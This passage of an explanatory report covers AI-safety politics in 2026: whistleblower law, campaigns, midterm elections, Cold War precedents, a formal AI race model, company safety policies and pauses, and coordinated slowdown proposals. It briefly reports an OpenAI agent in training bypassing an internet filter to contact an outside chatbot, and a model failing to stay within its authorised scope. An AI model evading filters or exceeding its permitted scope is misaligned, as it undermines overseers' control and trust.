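None of this quickly produced a federal law. In mid-September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By early October Congress had not agreed on any. One smaller result is easier to trace to Coxon. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify at a 5 October hearing while the council was considering a package of AI bills, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

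Opinion polls suggest that Coxon drew attention to the subject without changing many minds. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% a month earlier, a rise that could easily be noise. In a more direct comparison, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters in October 2026 said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Many people already held Coxon's view, so his effect was probably to make politicians talk about it more.

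Wiblin believes the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and it does not separate the effect of the hacks from that of the resignation. The hacks seem to have had the larger effect, since they also prompted warnings from people who had never heard of Coxon.

### Silence clauses and whistleblower law

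A smaller dispute at OpenAI is much better evidence that individuals can change something. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he thought OpenAI was not behaving responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article, and within a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the promise or take back their shares.

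The cause is unusually clear here. OpenAI changed its policy within days, Altman was responding directly to the report, and nothing else at the time would explain the change. Kokotajlo was not the only source of pressure, since Piper also obtained documents from others, but a few individuals made a lasting difference. In 2026, Coxon accused OpenAI of irresponsibility while still holding its shares, which he might have had to risk under the old terms.

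In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed this up with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to give up such agreements, accept anonymous reports and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

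Lawmakers have since filled part of that gap. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the possibility of one incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, which excludes many engineers.

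From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors and former staff, and the EU's AI Office has an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. These measures probably do little for an engineer on an American contract in San Francisco, where most frontier developers outside China employ their researchers.

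Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Wiblin sees signs that such protection might win a veto-proof majority. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law and won a seat in the House in November 2026, also wants federal protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

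These laws would have helped Coxon very little. He worked on training rather than safety incidents, he had no violation to report, and he published his warning on social media instead of taking it to a regulator. The laws are more useful to someone who knows that a company has hidden a failed safety test. Such disclosures could also give inspectors another way to learn about violations of an international agreement.

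### Campaigners and voters

Some outsiders try to persuade legislators one at a time. ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction and prohibit superintelligence until adequate safeguards and international agreements exist. Its *For Strategic Partners* also calls for mandatory emergency shutdown systems. By the group's own count, its staff had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by the spring of 2025, and more than 100 had backed its campaign by that December. If those figures are right, a handful of campaigners got many politicians to take a public position. Some of those politicians may have already agreed, though, and supporting a statement is much easier than voting for a law that the government opposes.

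Direct protests against the companies have achieved less. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop racing towards more powerful AI. Anthropic went on building its models. One man's protest gave it little reason to stop while its rivals kept going.

Local opponents of data centres have had more success. Lichtenberg reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A single organiser can matter in these disputes because a county board is small and few people usually attend its meetings. But the effect on catastrophic risk is doubtful, because a developer refused in one county can often build in another, and most residents object for reasons that have little to do with losing control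 of AI.

In November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

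That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a voter can call many things a major factor, and an exit poll cannot show how the same person would have voted without one of them. CBS News (2026) attributes the result mainly to the cost of living and a rejection of President Trump. An August survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation, found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic differences. But the survey cannot show whether opposition to data centres moved people towards the Democrats or whether people who had already turned against Trump also turned against an industry he supported.

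When the researchers asked voters about data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* describes another poll, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A new member of Congress therefore has good reason to act on electricity prices and less reason to spend political effort on a treaty with China.

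A few rich donors pushed in the opposite direction. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political fund that opposes strict regulation. The two largest networks of AI funds spent $50.7 million in the primaries and beat one of their targets, but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories. Even donors with far more influence than an ordinary voter could not overcome the public's dislike of AI.

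The movement as a whole changed who runs Congress's committees, and so who can force executives to testify. The margins were too wide for any single vote to matter. Democrats won Texas by 11 points, for instance. Campaigners who brought in many others had more effect than their own votes did, but nobody has measured how much any of them added.

Supporters of regulation won the election but still lack the votes to make law on their own. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the Democrats have neither the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster nor the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin thinks 60 votes for an AI bill are within reach with Republican help, but that overriding a veto would probably take another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face attack. He advises people to draft good legislation before then. If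 he is right, a few people with a workable bill ready could have far more influence in the weeks after such a shock than thousands of people have now.

### Scientists and soldiers in the Cold War

In the 1980s, opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by setting off small explosions underground. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended his country's tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought private scientists could help settle the question of cheating. In May 1986 his group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, advised Gorbachev.

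By July an American team was running seismometers at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, around 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, and it later set up two more stations. Seismometers can detect underground explosions by recording vibrations in the ground. The team found that the local rock carried these vibrations well, which made small explosions easier to detect than sceptics had assumed. Its work also showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners monitor one of its most secret areas, which many American officials had thought it would never do.

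How much this project changed is disputed. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between American and Soviet scientists influenced Gorbachev's policy on testing. Velikhov could take their arguments straight to Gorbachev, and in such a centralised state that could be enough to change a decision. The project cannot have caused the Soviet pause in testing, which began almost a year before the seismometers arrived. Gorbachev did extend the pause in August 1986, but he had extended it before and had his own economic and political reasons.

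In Washington the effect was smaller still. The House of Representatives voted that August to stop paying for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union accepted similar limits and monitoring, then dropped the plan before Ronald Reagan met Gorbachev in October. Reagan's officials said the United States had to test its weapons for as long as it relied on them. Cochran's team could answer the objection about cheating, but not this argument. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.

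In 1988 the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo cites as a model for work on AI. The private project had made such visits look less strange and may have made them easier to arrange, but the governments were already negotiating about testing by then. A treaty banning all tests followed only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

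Joseph Rotblat's career allows a comparison between resigning and organising. He left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The project's thousands of other workers built the bomb without him. In 1957 he helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear dangers in private. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

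Pugwash probably affected thinking about missile defence. At a meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences would encourage each side to build more missiles. Soviet participants were mostly sceptical at first, and the Soviet prime minister still rejected the argument in 1967. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Evangelista thinks that the scientists' discussions helped to change Soviet minds. But missile defences were expensive and did not work well, which gave both governments reason enough to limit them. The meetings were private and informal, so it is hard to know who persuaded whom. Rotblat also depended on Bertrand Russell, who lent his fame to the cause, and on Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who paid for the first conference.

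Stanislav Petrov had no movement behind him when he told his superiors that a Soviet missile warning was a false alarm. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at an early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. He reasoned that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missiles. David Hoffman tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on interviews with Petrov.

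Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the story is more complicated than the common claim that Petrov saved the world. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from other sources before launching. Petrov himself believed that a different officer would have passed on the alarm as genuine, because his colleagues were professional soldiers and he had more civilian training.

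Someone can doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war and still think he did an enormous amount of good. We can only guess at the probabilities, but suppose there was a 50% chance that another officer would have reported a real attack, and a 1% chance that the leadership would then have launched its missiles. Petrov's presence would have reduced the chance of nuclear war that night by half a percentage point. If such a war would have killed 100 million people, he saved 500,000 lives in expectation. With a launch probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 5,000.

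### Position, expertise and numbers

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember those whose acts seemed to matter. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, and officers whose good judgement made no difference are rarely written about. The same bias applies to resignations. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements by AI staff since 2023, and only Coxon's drew more than 100 million views. Those five had already attracted attention, so the typical resignation probably achieves much less. Someone considering leaving a company can expect a reaction closer to the one Sharma got, unless they have information that nobody else can provide.

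These successes were real, though the selection effect makes them look more common than they are. They came from position, expertise and numbers of people, usually in combination. Position gives the largest effect per person. Petrov was in the right post for a single night, and Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev directly. But few people hold such a post, and many who do would act just as the next candidate would. A company may also promote people partly because they don't cause trouble, which would make those best placed to object among the least likely to do so.

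More people can contribute through expertise. Cochran held no public office, but he and his colleagues knew how to test a claim that politicians had been arguing about for years. Their results stayed useful whoever was in power. Expertise helps most when the obstacle is a factual question, such as whether anyone can detect a small explosion or a hidden training run. It helps much less when a government understands the facts and wants to continue anyway, as Reagan's did with nuclear testing.

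Passing legislation usually takes many supporters, and one more person adds least when many are already involved. Organisers and people who act early are exceptions because they change what others think is possible. For example, Hubinger took some risk by publicly agreeing with Coxon in a few sentences. His agreement meant that someone on Anthropic's own staff had confirmed a former employee's opinion.

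Apart from Petrov's decision, the best-supported successes made it easier for other people to act together. When OpenAI gave up its silence clauses, former employees could publicly compare what they knew without risking their savings. The seismic stations weakened the argument that nobody could check compliance with a test ban. But former employees still had to speak, and two governments still had to decide that they wanted a ban.

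## Why companies find it hard to slow down alone

Even a chief executive who shares the employees' fears has to consider that rivals may carry on if the company slows or stops alone. Whether the company can accept that risk depends on how close those rivals are and how much it would lose if one of them finished first. A mathematical model from 2013 shows how this pressure can lead to disaster even when every competitor wants to avoid one. The companies' conduct in 2026 partly fits the model.

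### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

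A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a stronger one by skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams keep cutting safety until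 these two effects balance, at *s* = µ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 0.8, a team that drops to 0.79 becomes about one percentage point more likely to win. That raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by 0.01/2 = 0.005. The team gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to follow. They stop at 0.5, where a further drop of 0.01 would add and subtract the same amount, 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options.

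A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The runner-up stops competing once *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which happens when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

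| What teams know | Winner's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

These formulas hold while µ is small. Above a certain value, which differs from row to row, some winners choose complete safety and other expressions for the risk apply. With µ set at 1, the full equations give these chances of disaster:

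| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With µ, the importance of ability, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are more likely to include one strong enough to win without taking safety risks.

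Surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues have teams choose separately, with no way to bind one another, so this result may not apply to arms control, which relies on openness. They acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

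### What the model leaves out

Much of the danger in the model comes from its assumption that the first team to finish takes everything. Real companies earn money along the way, and the second to release a product can still do well. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work produces a more reliable product that customers prefer. It leaves out courts, regulators and angry employees. However, it also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is running. Real developers disagree about the risk, and one that underestimates it will take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

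In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues model a race whose outcome depends on how long it lasts. Careless developers move faster but risk setbacks that can wipe out their gains. If supremacy is close, they win at society's expense, much as in the 2013 model. But if it is far off, self-interest and the common good conflict only under some conditions. Under others, society would gain if developers took more risks, so strict safety rules would do harm.

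Which model fits better therefore depends partly on how soon the race will end. Companies that expect AI to automate AI research within a year or two will behave as if they are in the short race, even if they are wrong.

### Safety policies and their exits

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. In February 2025, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for almost a week of tests, and called even this short delay painful. The tests found the model less capable than his staff had feared.

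A year later, Anthropic gave up a much more demanding promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles the race model's last case, where the leader's precautions depend on its lead.

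Other companies' policies also allowed their safety commitments to depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

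Such clauses have a reasonable justification. If anyone can already use an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint protects almost no one and loses it customers. But this is the "someone else would do it" argument, and it can be abused in the same way. When several companies have such a clause, one careless developer can give all of them grounds to lower their standards. The company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether the conditions are met.

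### The pauses of 2026

The companies slowed down more than one might expect given these incentives. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on models it meant to release. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, it used the time to strengthen security, run simulated attacks and expand monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

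OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause can't have delayed the release much. The security work was more disruptive. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI soon stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

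Anthropic paused a narrower range of work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The broadest pause came in September. Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training had bypassed an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. It tied the restart to new safeguards instead of a date, so the length of the pause is hard to establish. OpenAI's leaders later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

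On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the decision came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference. The company therefore missed a prominent launch. By late November, OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and another internal model, so neither decision had stopped it from developing stronger systems for long.

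Unlike the other delays, Anthropic's delay on 30 November was not prompted by an incident. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the long initial stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would extend the delay if its safety and security were still not good enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

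Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. METR had also recently found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. At that speed, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months a year earlier.

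The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise could have many causes, but this one is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay ruins a company.

These pauses are consistent with the race model, which allows for some precautions, especially by leaders. Every delay with a known length was shorter than the few months that Amodei says separate the leading companies. The Hugging Face attack also made a disaster seem more likely, which gave each company more reason to fear what would happen if it won. No company has shown that it would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it.

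Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Some independent support comes from September, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

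But a company gives up much less by admitting a few evaluators than by losing months of progress. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company must stay near the front to set the standard, so its example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. If the standard at the front is still far too low, as he thinks, setting it isn't worth encouraging the race.

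### Proposals for slowing down together

Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

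His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who could check whether companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. In the second essay he proposed a federal law that would also require risk assessments and independent testing, and let the government block dangerous models. He calls for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

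The waiting period addresses the race directly, since it slows the process by which a small lead could turn into a large one. Lifland estimates its effect on two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

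These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second row is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but considers the delays far too short. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, which no slowdown in one country can provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development while it seeks an international deal.

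People also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, reply that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Lifland would cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Compute is easier to measure, but the cap would become looser as researchers learn to do more with each chip.

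OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, log-perplexity, on 22 November. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began answering long-standing questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

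Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He set no first limit and no date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he also didn't settle who would verify compliance.

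Perplexity has two serious weaknesses as a measure. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The scores also don't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training made the models far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements.

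By publishing its scores, OpenAI also showed competitors more clearly where it stands. In the race model, that knowledge can increase the danger. But companies that want to agree on a limit need to know each other's positions, and one of them has to reveal information first. Pachocki's decision to do so is therefore more useful than another general call for cooperation, though it commits OpenAI to very little.

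On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a joint agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but that nobody can enforce it in court. A promise without penalties could still help if each company would rather keep it as long as the others do (an assurance game), but not if each would gain by breaking it whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

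The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. With a law like this, American companies would not have to trust one another to slow down. But it would need a workable test for superintelligence, and Congress would have to pass it over the objections of a president who opposes even much milder rules.

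### Competition law

If the companies tried to agree on a pause without a law, they could be prosecuted. American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products looks much like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

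Companies that agree to pause AI development together may break antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it depended on the claim that competition itself was harmful. Companies defending a joint pause would have to make a very similar argument about AI.

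Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But a company may pause on its own, and rivals may jointly ask Congress to regulate them. Courts are also more tolerant of shared technical standards, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A public offer to pause if others do is riskier, since acceptance could amount to an agreement. Altman has said that companies should not wait for legislation or exemptions before improving their safeguards, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. That is sound advice for safeguards a company can adopt alone, but an exemption or a law matters most for a long pause, which no company would want to make by itself.

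### Self-interest and opposition to any slowdown

Some critics think the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that the company's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers later took Amodei's first essay for marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares.

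Lobbying is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than essays are, and its lobbying is more open to criticism. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft. Anthropic could respond to the criticism by backing a bill that contains what Amodei proposed.

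Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, however. Outside evaluators would be useful whatever Anthropic's reasons for inviting them, as long as the company doesn't control what they report.

Others oppose any slowdown. Amodei gives a moving argument for speed, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a slowdown that delayed this by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk below that should reject the slowdown.

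White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports independent evaluators but wants companies to spread AI's benefits faster. He also warns against letting a handful of companies control AI. Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks "whoever wins AI, wins", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American warnings fearmongering.

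## Why states find it hard to slow down alone

Congress could make every American AI company slow down at once. That would solve the problem of competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not between the United States and China. No court or legislature has authority over both countries, and their governments care about AI for military as well as commercial reasons.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the basic difficulty in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, it usually makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. This can happen even when nobody wants a war, because no government can be certain of its neighbours' intentions, which may change under new leaders. Some weapons cause less alarm than others. A fortress is less threatening than a tank because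 it can't cross the border. Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI, like the tank, can be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and outsiders can't tell which it intends. This uncertainty pushes all sides to escalate because they fear being exploited, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Steps that one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, according to *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*.

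A government that falls behind may fear for its country's independence, whereas a company risks losing customers or going bankrupt. Governments can also use force. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that if a state thought a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, it might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories and gamble that the war would stay limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, more likely to turn into war.

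Fear can drive a state to race even when its rival is far behind. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the American government to allow time for more calculations. These showed that ignition was very unlikely, but he and his colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains the government's haste partly by its uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

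### Official positions in Washington and Beijing

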